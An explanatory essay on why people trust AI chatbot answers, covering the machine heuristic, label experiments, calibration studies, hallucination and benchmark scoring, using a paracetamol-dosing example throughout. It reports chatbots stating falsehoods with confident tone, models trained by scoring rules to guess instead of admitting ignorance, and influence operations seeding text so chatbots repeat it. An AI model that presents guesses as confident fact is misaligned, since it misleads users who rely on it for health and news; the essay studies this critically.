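# Trusting AI statements because they come from a machine

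## Three reasons to believe what a machine says

People sometimes accept what an artificial intelligence (AI) system tells them because they believe machines are objective and have nothing to gain by lying. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have each studied some part of this belief, often as trust in AI. It matters most for chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people now ask them questions where a wrong answer can cause harm. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

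Suppose a woman with toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. It immediately answers 4,000 milligrams, or eight 500 mg tablets, with no caveats. *Paracetamol for adults*, the British NHS's guidance, sets the same limit of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. But according to the guidance, someone who weighs less than 50 kg may need a lower dose, and people should avoid taking paracetamol with other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies. So the chatbot's figure is right for most adults but may be too high for her if she weighs 47 kg or took a flu remedy at lunch. She has to decide whether to believe the chatbot without knowing any of this.

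She might believe it simply because a machine produced it. This reason is *machine status*, the fact that a statement came from a machine, apart from anything known about how reliable that machine is. It is an odd reason because it is the same whatever the statement says and whichever machine produced it. It would support a figure of 6,000 mg as well as one of 4,000 mg, and it would count equally for the best chatbot on the market and for a free app that somebody put together over a weekend.

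Or she might go by the system's *track record*, meaning how often it has been right on questions like this one. Somebody has to have checked the earlier answers. If she has asked this chatbot twenty questions about medicines and never checked an answer, she has no record of its accuracy. Researchers compile such records. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* tested two chatbots with four patient questions on 20 cancer drugs and compared the answers with a specialist centre's fact sheets. Mean accuracy was 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini.

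A system's record on one kind of question may not carry over to other questions or other systems. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four chatbots whether the medicines of 100 elderly patients needed adjusting for weak kidneys. They scored 1,600 answers for correctness, completeness and sourcing. For three of the four chatbots, the scores fell as the patients' kidney function got worse, so a good record on patients with better kidney function would have misled anyone asking about the sicker ones. The study used models from October 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the finding that accuracy varies with the kind of case is less likely to go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of such studies, lists one that found ChatGPT-4 about 84%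 accurate on drug doses and another that found ChatGPT 50% accurate on questions to a drug information centre. The philosopher Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, concludes that no single percentage could describe a chatbot's reliability, because it varies with the system, the date, the topic and the wording of the question.

Or she can pick up the packet and read the leaflet. This is *checking*, and she then believes the figure because of the leaflet. At most, she learned from the chatbot what to look for. The check has to use a different source, because asking the same chatbot whether it is sure only gets her more output from the source she is trying to check.

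Users rarely sort their reasons this way. Digital Trends' *My friend has cancer. I saw her ask ChatGPT for medical advice* describes a 24-year-old in treatment for breast cancer who sent ChatGPT a photograph of a painkiller and asked whether she could take two. She said she had gone to a chatbot because it was easier to get answers from and because she no longer knew what was real on the internet. The first reason is convenience, and the second is that the chatbot looks good compared with the people who write web pages, whom she no longer trusts.

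### The argument from machine status

That comparison is close to an argument in the Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, an essay from 2024. A chatbot has no beliefs, agenda or values of its own, and no good or ill intentions. Someone who feels surrounded by deceivers may therefore come to see it as the one neutral voice. Set out in full, with the steps that usually go unspoken, the reasoning runs like this:

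1. An AI system is a machine, and machines have no motives.
2. Lying takes a motive to deceive.
3. So an AI system does not lie.
4. What a source says is true if the source does not lie.
5. So what an AI system says is true.

In conversation, people tend to give only steps 1, 3 and 5: the machine has no motives, so it doesn't lie, so what it says is true. But the argument also needs steps 2 and 4. It is logically valid, meaning that step 5 must be true if steps 1, 2 and 4 are, so anyone who rejects step 5 has to say which of those three is false.

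A more modest version of the argument is probably closer to what a thoughtful user has in mind. Human statements can be wrong for several reasons, including deliberate deception. A machine doesn't deliberately deceive, so, other things being equal, its statements are *more likely* to be true than a person's. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that other things are equal.

Neither version includes anything about how a particular machine performs, so the woman with toothache could go through all five steps without knowing which chatbot she was using.

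### How a language model produces an answer

The machine behind a chatbot is a *language model*, a program that developers build by having it predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early guesses are close to random. After each one, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, and over a vast amount of text the predictions become good. Nobody labels this text true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out; the model gets examples of fluent writing and has to match their patterns. Developers then train the model on feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into two main forms. In one, rewards are based on human judgements of which answers are better. In the other, used for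 mathematics and computer code, rewards depend on whether the answer passes a check for correctness. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, often including web search, to make the product that people use.

A calculator applies fixed rules of arithmetic, so the same keys give the same result every time. A database lookup fetches a stored entry. When an online shop shows that an item is out of stock, which is Magnus's example of a machine output he readily believes, the site has fetched an entry that a person or another system put there. A language model working without search has no such entry for the maximum dose of paracetamol. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the text they trained on. The model composes "4,000 milligrams" piece by piece, as a likely continuation of the question,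 and because the process is partly random, the same question can get a different answer on another day. The difference can be small. When Barbonus and colleagues repeated their questions eight days later, overall scores did not change significantly. A chatbot that searches the web first may well have the NHS page to work from, which makes it more like a lookup, but the model still composes the sentence that the user reads. These differences don't establish how often that sentence is right, but they do mean that people can't judge chatbots by their experience with calculators.

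### Trust, reliance and the qualities of a source

*Trust*, in the plain sense, is accepting what a source says without checking it, because one is confident in the source. The woman trusts the chatbot if she reads "eight tablets" and is confident enough in the answer not to check the leaflet. *Reliance* is acting on a source's output, whatever one thinks of the source. She relies on the chatbot if she takes the eighth tablet because of its answer, even if she has doubts.

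How much people say they trust AI often differs from how much they rely on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. A questionnaire alone would have recorded the distrust without showing that people relied on the AI as much as on the human.

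Many philosophers use "trust" in a stricter sense than the plain one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes an influential test from Annette Baier, by which misplaced trust can leave a person betrayed, while misplaced reliance can only leave them disappointed. The philosopher Mackenzie Graham, writing in The Conversation, gives the example of someone whose prizewinning tulips die. If Roxy promised to water them and carelessly let them die, the owner may rightly feel betrayed, but feeling betrayed by a failed automatic sprinkler would be a mistake. By that standard, some philosophers hold that nobody can really trust an AI system, only rely on it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat these systems as things one can trust, whatever the correct theory is. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon".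 The plain sense of the word is enough for asking whether she should have read the leaflet, and it leaves that dispute open.

The usual view in philosophy, which Magnus takes from Miranda Fricker, is that a source must be both sincere and competent to deserve such confidence. *Sincerity* is saying only what one believes, so a friend who misremembers the limit as ten tablets and says ten is still sincere. *Competence* is being likely to have true beliefs, or to give true answers, on the matter in question. A pharmacist is competent about paracetamol but may know nothing about boilers. Because the definition includes giving true answers, a machine can count as competent whether or not machines have beliefs.

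The chatbot's answer was also confident, but stated confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the statements are true. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this in 15 language models with 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were sums. Others had answers that nobody could work out from a desk, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model had to pick one of four options and give a probability that it was right. The measure was the Brier score: take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and admits it, giving 25% every time, scores 0.1875.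 Someone who is right 70% of the time and claims certainty every time scores 0.30, which is worse, despite knowing far more.

Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question answered only 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the model's extra correct answers should have put it further ahead, but the volunteer was better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. Developers have since released newer models, but the gap between accuracy and calibration is not specific to the models tested.

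A chatbot's expression of confidence is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues from this that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. That claim looks too strong for the best models in ConfidenceBench, whose stated probabilities served them about as well as the volunteer's did, but about right for the bottom five. The woman with toothache never asked for a probability, so she has only the chatbot's firm tone to go on, and she doesn't know how well that tone tracks its accuracy.

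### True beliefs without warrant, and false ones with it

*Warrant* is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, such as good evidence or a reliable source. Her belief about the dose has warrant if she got it from the leaflet.

Someone can have good reason to believe a false statement, or believe a true one without good reason. Graham's article in The Conversation describes a person who says it is raining, but has only guessed and happens to be right. A listener who found out about the guess would still feel let down. Eight tablets may be the correct limit for the woman, but she is in a similar position if she would have believed any number a machine gave her, including twelve.

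Suppose she does read the leaflet, but the printer has made an error in it. Her belief is false, but she was still careful and reasonable in forming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that trust between people can rest on good evidence even when the person trusted turns out not to deserve it.

Even if AI systems are usually right, that would not be enough to justify believing a statement because a machine made it. If a chatbot answers 98 of every 100 dosage questions correctly, a user who knows this has an excellent reason to believe its next answer. A user who doesn't know it, and believes the answer because a machine gave it, will be right just as often, but would have been equally sure of a chatbot that was right half the time. Philosophers disagree about whether this second user's belief is justified. Some hold that a belief is justified whenever a reliable process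 produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. Even on their view, much depends on how the user's habit is described. Believing this chatbot about doses is reliable, but the reliability of believing whatever a machine says also depends on how accurate all the other machines are.

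## Why people expect machines to be objective

The *machine heuristic* is communication researchers' term for the habit of believing something because a machine produced it. It is a mental shortcut in which people assume that what a machine does is accurate, objective and unbiased. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media at Penn State, introduced the idea in 2008, proposing that people assume a computer selects news objectively and without ideological bias. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) traces the idea to an experiment that Sundar and Clifford Nass published in 2001. Readers rated news as higher in quality when they believed a computer, rather than an editor, had selected it, but they didn't find it more credible or like it more. Researchers have since extended the idea to machines that write news and to chatbots.

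### From cue to judgement

*Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022) describes how the shortcut is supposed to work. A cue, such as a robot icon or an algorithm's name in a byline, shows the user that the source is a machine. This reminds the user of a belief they already hold about machines in general. The user then judges the content in light of that belief and trusts it more than the same words from a person. This takes almost no effort, which is useful online, where nobody has time to look into every source.

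If the woman with toothache thinks this way, she sees a chatbot, has a vague sense that machines are exact, and finds "4,000 milligrams" convincing. But the process can fail at any step. She might not notice the cue, might hold a different belief about machines, or might care so much more about the answer's content than its source that the belief makes no difference.

The heuristic also has a negative form, so people are quite likely to hold a different belief about machines. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied content moderation, which means deciding which posts a website should remove. Some users thought machines would do this more accurately and precisely than people, while others thought machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. Knowing that a decision comes from a machine can therefore raise or lower trust, depending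 on which belief comes to mind. Users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines, so some apparent trust in machines may be distrust of people. The young cancer patient who had lost faith in the internet fits that pattern.

*Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item questionnaire to measure how strongly a person holds the belief, using three surveys with 1,129 participants in all. In the first, 270 people answered open-ended questions, and the researchers drew up candidate statements from the answers and their own definition. In the second, 448 people rated the statements, and the researchers used a statistical technique called factor analysis to find which ratings tended to rise and fall together. The third tested whether the same groupings appeared among 411 new participants. The researchers also identified six sets of words for machines that together make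 up the belief: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

The heuristic includes negative views of machines as well as positive ones, as the terms "rigid" and "superfluous" show. Rigidity can be part of the appeal, since a rigid system doesn't bend rules for friends, but it also doesn't make exceptions when they are needed, such as for a patient who weighs only 47 kg.

Earlier studies used shorter questionnaires. Wischnewski and Krämer asked participants how much they agreed with four statements, such as that work done by a machine is unbiased, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.79, just below the midpoint. Waddell used two statements about news written by algorithms and got an average of 2.89. So the typical participant mildly rejected the heuristic when asked about it directly. People may still use it without being aware of it, but these results count against the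 idea that most people simply think machines are objective.

The ideal that the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call *mechanical objectivity* is older than computers. In the nineteenth century, scientists who compiled atlases of plants, bodies and crystals began to worry that they and their illustrators were tidying up nature to suit their theories. Many turned to photography and self-recording instruments because a camera has no theory that could bias the image. They wanted freedom from human interference, though a photograph without it can still be blurred. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* explains that algorithms inherited the reputation for objectivity because a person needs great self-discipline to follow a rule the same way every time, while a machine has no will that could tempt it to deviate.

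### Experiments that change only the label

To find out what machine status does, a researcher has to hold everything else constant: same words, same performance, different name on the label.

Sundar and Jinyoung Kim ran an early experiment of this kind, *Machine Heuristic* (2019), on buying airline tickets. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, they recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant looked for a flight with the help of a machine or human chat agent, which then asked for credit card details. Participants said they were more willing to give their details to the machine than to the human. The kind of agent made a difference only for people who already believed in the heuristic, as measured by five statements.

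Sundar suggested that people think machines don't gossip and don't intend to use people's data unlawfully. This is the first step of the argument from machine status, that machines have no motives. He also warned that those who run a machine may well intend to use the data unlawfully. The experiment is weak evidence about whether people believe what machines say, because participants only stated an intention, and trusting a machine to keep a secret is different from trusting its answers.

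Experiments with news are more relevant because participants judge credibility. In July 2023, Waddell had 820 Americans read a short article about the weather or the stock market. The byline was either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions added a contentious claim, such as that the high temperatures were evidence of climate change, because people might value a machine's neutrality more on a divisive subject. Some participants also had to look at a notice about the author for five seconds before reading.

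At most 53% of participants who saw no notice could later say who had written the article, compared with about 98% of those who saw one. This suggests that readers often miss an ordinary byline. Overall, participants rated the article's credibility at 5.24 out of 7 under the human byline and 5.04 under the algorithm's, but the difference was statistically significant (too large to attribute comfortably to chance) only among those who had seen the notice. Ratings of bias, where the heuristic should help a machine most, were about the same for both bylines. The contentious claims didn't change these results. Waddell also cites Graefe and Bohlken's pooled analysis of 12 earlier experiments, which found no difference in credibility between human and automated authors.

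Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate tweet in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The kind of profile had no significant effect on how credible, objective, biased or accurate the participants found the source, but those who believed more strongly in the heuristic gave more favourable ratings on all four. This is odd, because a belief about machines should raise ratings of the bot but not of the journalist. Similarly, in Waddell's data, participants who agreed with the heuristic found the articles more credible, although the byline barely affected how much they agreed with it. Perhaps the questionnaires partly measure a general readiness to believe things. That can't fully explain the results, because Jung and colleagues found a difference between bot and journalist among the strongest believers, though this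 is weaker evidence because they hadn't planned that analysis.

Wischnewski and Krämer's experiment gives a better idea of what belief in the heuristic does. They had 477 people read an article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany, supposedly by a journalist or by an algorithm (humans had in fact written all of it). They left out of the analysis anyone who had no opinion on the subject. On average, the two bylines earned about the same trust. But the effect of the byline varied with how strongly the reader believed in the heuristic, and their fitted equation shows by how much. On a seven-point trust scale:

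advantage of the human byline = 0.95 − 0.22 × belief in the heuristic

The human byline adds 0.73 points among readers who completely reject the heuristic (a belief score of 1), while the AI byline adds 0.59 among those who completely accept it (a score of 7). The two bylines do equally well at a score of about 4.3, close to the average belief of 3.79. The label can therefore affect readers even when its average effect is near zero, because some rate the machine higher, others rate it lower, and the two groups roughly cancel out.

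Wischnewski and Krämer had also hoped that an AI byline would make readers fairer to articles they disagreed with. The byline did narrow the gap in trust between those articles and ones readers agreed with, but by lowering trust in the latter.

Two more recent experiments support the same conclusion. In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) found that people judged AI and human news articles and social media posts mostly equally credible, with a slight preference for human posts. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an AI label made little difference to how much people trusted comments with faulty reasoning. The average trust rating was 2.93 with the AI label and 2.83 with no label. Comments with a human label earned significantly more trust than either.

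### When the label helps the machine

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) found that people attributed more confidence to machines than to humans. None of their seven experiments involved reading anything an AI had written. In the first, 113 people watched two agents try to spot which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. One agent was supposedly another participant and the other a robot, but the same formulas generated their choices and reaction times, so they performed equally well. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also considered the robot more trustworthy and competent.

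The difference remained when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It also appeared in a quiz about which of two countries has more people, though the averages were closer there, at 63 and 59. It also affected what people did. In one version, 52 participants chose first and then saw an adviser's choice. When the adviser disagreed with them, their odds of switching were about four times as high if it was an algorithm, according to the fitted model.

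Then the researchers changed the task to naming the emotion on a face, and the machine's overall advantage disappeared. Participants now rated the two agents about equally confident, trustworthy and competent.

Their last experiment helps to explain why. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still considered the one that had done better earlier to be more confident, trustworthy and competent. Since both were machines, the difference came from a belief about accuracy that participants carried over from the first phase. People in the earlier experiments very likely brought a similar belief, that computers are good at detecting patterns and remembering populations but not especially good at reading faces.

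The argument from machine status is about sincerity. But if Colombatto and Fleming are right, the label works mainly by leading people to assume competence, and those assumptions differ from task to task. They also weaken with experience, at least a little. In the first experiment, the robot's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched more of its choices.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

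Research on advice has produced similarly conflicting findings. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015, after experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

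*Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite of algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people estimating something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, moved their estimates closer to advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from other people.

The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than those names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg's mostly had no feedback on the quality of the advice. Someone who expects a machine to be perfect will be happy with it until they see it make an error, and may then stop using it. On this reading, aversion arises when people who rely on the machine heuristic see evidence against it. They can overreact, since a model that makes mistakes may still make fewer than a person.

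People's trust in machines also depends on the subject matter. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) says that people appreciate algorithms mainly for analytical and predictive tasks, and are reluctant to accept AI as a judge of moral questions because they think it lacks empathy and moral understanding. Everett and colleagues likewise found that people say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* describes a related pattern in consumer recommendations, the "word-of-machine" effect, in which people consider AI more competent than a human at recommending something useful but less competent at recommending something enjoyable.

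People's trust in a machine also depends on whom it is compared with. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which students trying to detect AI-generated fake news relied more on ChatGPT than on human peers. But *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of health advice in which people found nurses more credible than AI. Unlike the students' peers, nurses are experts on the subject in question. Wischnewski and Krämer describe an earlier attempt to reconcile the two literatures, in which the adviser's apparent expertise explained whether people preferred the human or the algorithm. A sensible person would consider an adviser's expertise whether or not the adviser was a machine.

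The AI label can still do harm where people favour the machine. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, who were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if it came from an AI.

### What surveys add

Surveys don't show widespread public faith in AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted that February. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, far more than expected a positive one. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Most people who never use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons for not using them.

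Even so, about half of adults used chatbots, and six in ten said they read the AI summaries above search results. Three in ten said chatbots helped them stay informed, and only 5% said chatbots made this harder. Pew Research Center (2026) followed up in June with a health survey of 3,488 adults. A quarter said they used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and nearly everyone who used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful.

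People who distrust the AI industry still use its products, just as someone can dislike oil companies and drive to work. General attitudes to AI are therefore a poor guide to whether people believe a given answer, and so is whether they call it helpful. The woman with toothache would probably call "eight tablets" a helpful answer whether or not it was the right one for her.

### How much machine status does by itself

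In the news experiments, an AI label lowered ratings by an average of between zero and about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. In Colombatto and Fleming's pattern and quiz tasks, the label raised the machine's trustworthiness by between a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. It had no overall effect with emotions. Other influences are often much stronger. In Wischnewski and Krämer's study, readers' trust was 1.16 points lower for an article they disagreed with than for one they agreed with, while the average difference between the bylines was 0.09 points.

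The AI label also doesn't seem to make text more persuasive. The Russian university HSE describes a study in which people tended to prefer an AI's answers when they didn't know who had written them, but shifted towards the human answers once they knew. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which chatbots argued against such beliefs and reduced them "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

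AI's statements appeal to people partly because of how they are presented. People surveyed for *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) often found AI's explanations simpler and better structured than those of human professionals, and its objective tone increased their trust. This makes it hard to separate the machine heuristic from the effect of fluent writing in everyday use. A reader who believes a chatbot because it "sounds objective" is responding to a style that a human could also use. Citations can also increase trust. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and found that they trusted answers with citations more without feeling any need to check them.

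The best evidence that people use this heuristic in everyday life comes from interviews. In *When the source is a bot*, about a dozen participants trusted Bing Chat because they assumed that machines are more objective than people. One of them asked, "What do I know compared to it?" But nobody reasoned this way about Google, where they scrolled through the results and decided for themselves which pages to open. Google's search engine is also a machine, so if being a machine were enough, these participants should have deferred to its top result in the same way. The researchers suggest that the chat interface explains the difference, because the chatbot composes the answer itself. Someone who sincerely says she believed a chatbot because it was a machine may therefore be mistaken about her reasons, and would perhaps have been more careful with the same claim in a list of links.

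## Why a source that does not lie can still be wrong

A bathroom scale has no motive to deceive anyone, but it can still be wrong. If it reads four kilograms too high, a woman who weighs 47 kg will see 51 on the display and wrongly conclude that the warning about paracetamol for people under 50 kg doesn't apply to her.

Step 4 of the argument from machine status is that what a source says is true if the source does not lie. The faulty scale is a counterexample because it gives the wrong weight without lying. Step 4 leaves out the possibility that a source that never lies can still be mistaken if it lacks competence.

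The example doesn't refute the modest version of the argument, because that version applies only when other things are equal. Often they aren't, and then a source's competence can easily matter more than its honesty.

### Honesty and accuracy on a yes-or-no question

Suppose the woman with toothache wants to know whether her flu remedy contains paracetamol, and she can ask either a human expert or a machine. The expert's beliefs on such questions are right 95% of the time, but he lies on a random 5% of questions by stating the opposite of what he believes.

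He can end up telling the truth in two ways. His belief can be right and he can state it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Or his belief can be wrong and he can lie about it, so that the lie happens to be true, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Altogether:

chance that the expert speaks truly = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The machine never lies, but it gives a false answer to one question in five. The liar gives a false answer to fewer than one in ten, so she should ask the liar.

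The expert could lie much more often and still be the better source. If he lies with probability *l*, his answer is true with probability 0.95 − 0.9*l*, which falls to the machine's 0.80 only when he lies on about one question in six. The modest argument is partly right, because an honest machine as competent as the expert would be right 95% of the time, 4.5 percentage points more often than he is. But the machine in the example is 15 points less competent than he is, so its honesty can't make up the difference.

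The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers and that lies are random. If she asks for a dose instead, a mistaken expert who lies will probably name another wrong dose, so the 0.0025 shrinks to almost nothing, which hardly changes the result. The assumption that lies are random matters more, because a pharmacist who earns a commission on one brand may lie constantly about that brand and about nothing else. His average honesty would then be a poor guide when she asks about it. It is reasonable to worry about motives when a source has a particular reason to lie about the question at hand.

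### How a language model arrives at a falsehood

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For a paper on the subject, OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace errors of this kind to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because the same patterns recur in thousands of words. But nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can get it right only by luck or if its training text included the date, preferably many times. Einstein's birthday appears on many websites, while an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary.

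They also prove roughly how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on a statistical idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she has never caught is then about 20%. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear only once can be used to estimate how many never appear at all, and the model can only guess at those.

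A more general result covers other kinds of error. A program that wrote only true sentences could also sort true sentences from false ones, because it would give the false ones almost no probability. Writing only truths is therefore at least as hard as sorting them from falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that a newly trained model's error rate in writing should be at least about twice its error rate in sorting. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so cleaning up the text cannot by itself eliminate hallucination.

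"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, did calculations, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be much use as a chatbot.

Real training text contains errors, and models repeat some of them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists common human misconceptions among the reasons models are unreliable, alongside hallucination and poor reasoning. By one technical definition, a repeated error isn't a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is whatever belongs to the body of documents the model learns from. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate only when it stated something that isn't in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia had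 the wrong dose of paracetamol and the model repeated it, the framework would count the answer as a fact, even though it could harm someone who followed it.

Some of the false text was written to deceive. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that political campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically so that chatbots will repeat it. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that an answer about a candidate may just reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". Even if machines have no motives (step 1 of the argument), the people who wrote the text may, and a chatbot can pass on their lies without lying itself. However, in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

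Other wrong answers were once true. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in May and June 2025. Pope Francis had died that April, but three of the four chatbots named him as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot did so in an answer that also included the date of his death.

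A chatbot that can search the web is less likely to give outdated information, but it can still use the wrong page or misread what it finds. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster that Donald Trump had put tariffs on "fentanyl-related items" from Canada and Mexico. According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not doing enough about fentanyl trafficking. For Radio France, Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with material from a comedy segment.

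A model can also make mistakes in how it handles a question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time. The model processes text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't handle the letters one by one. DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Models can also make mistakes when a question differs slightly from a familiar one. For example, a model trained on many versions of a riddle about feathers and lead may give the usual answer to an unusual version.

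The EBU and BBC report that when the Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they hadn't been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

### Why guessing pays

None of this explains why a model doesn't output "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Developers could in principle train it to, and they try, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the developers' own tests undermine this effort.

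Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential ones. Nine of them mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that doesn't know an answer will therefore score higher on average if it guesses. Even a random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point. If developers choose and adjust their models to do well on these benchmarks, they will end up with models that guess.

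The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers. Pick a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, because multiplying it by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So a model gets the best score by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and responding "I don't know" otherwise.

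With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it would do better to abstain. Under the usual rule, which has no penalty for wrong answers, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6, and the difference is due only to the scoring.

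Some human exams already work like this, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in each question's instructions, so that one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. They also want the main benchmarks to do this, because a model that did well on a separate hallucination test would still score lower than models that guess on the other benchmarks.

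The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong answer about a dose can injure the woman with toothache, while "I don't know, ask a pharmacist" means a short walk. She would want a very high threshold for that question, and perhaps a low one for the name of an actor in a film. If the threshold is raised to 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

The mathematics is simple and certain, but it is less certain how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark scoring, since developers also train models in ways that have little to do with benchmarks. The trade-off is easy to find in practice. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) compares Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. The newer model abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net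 score was slightly lower.

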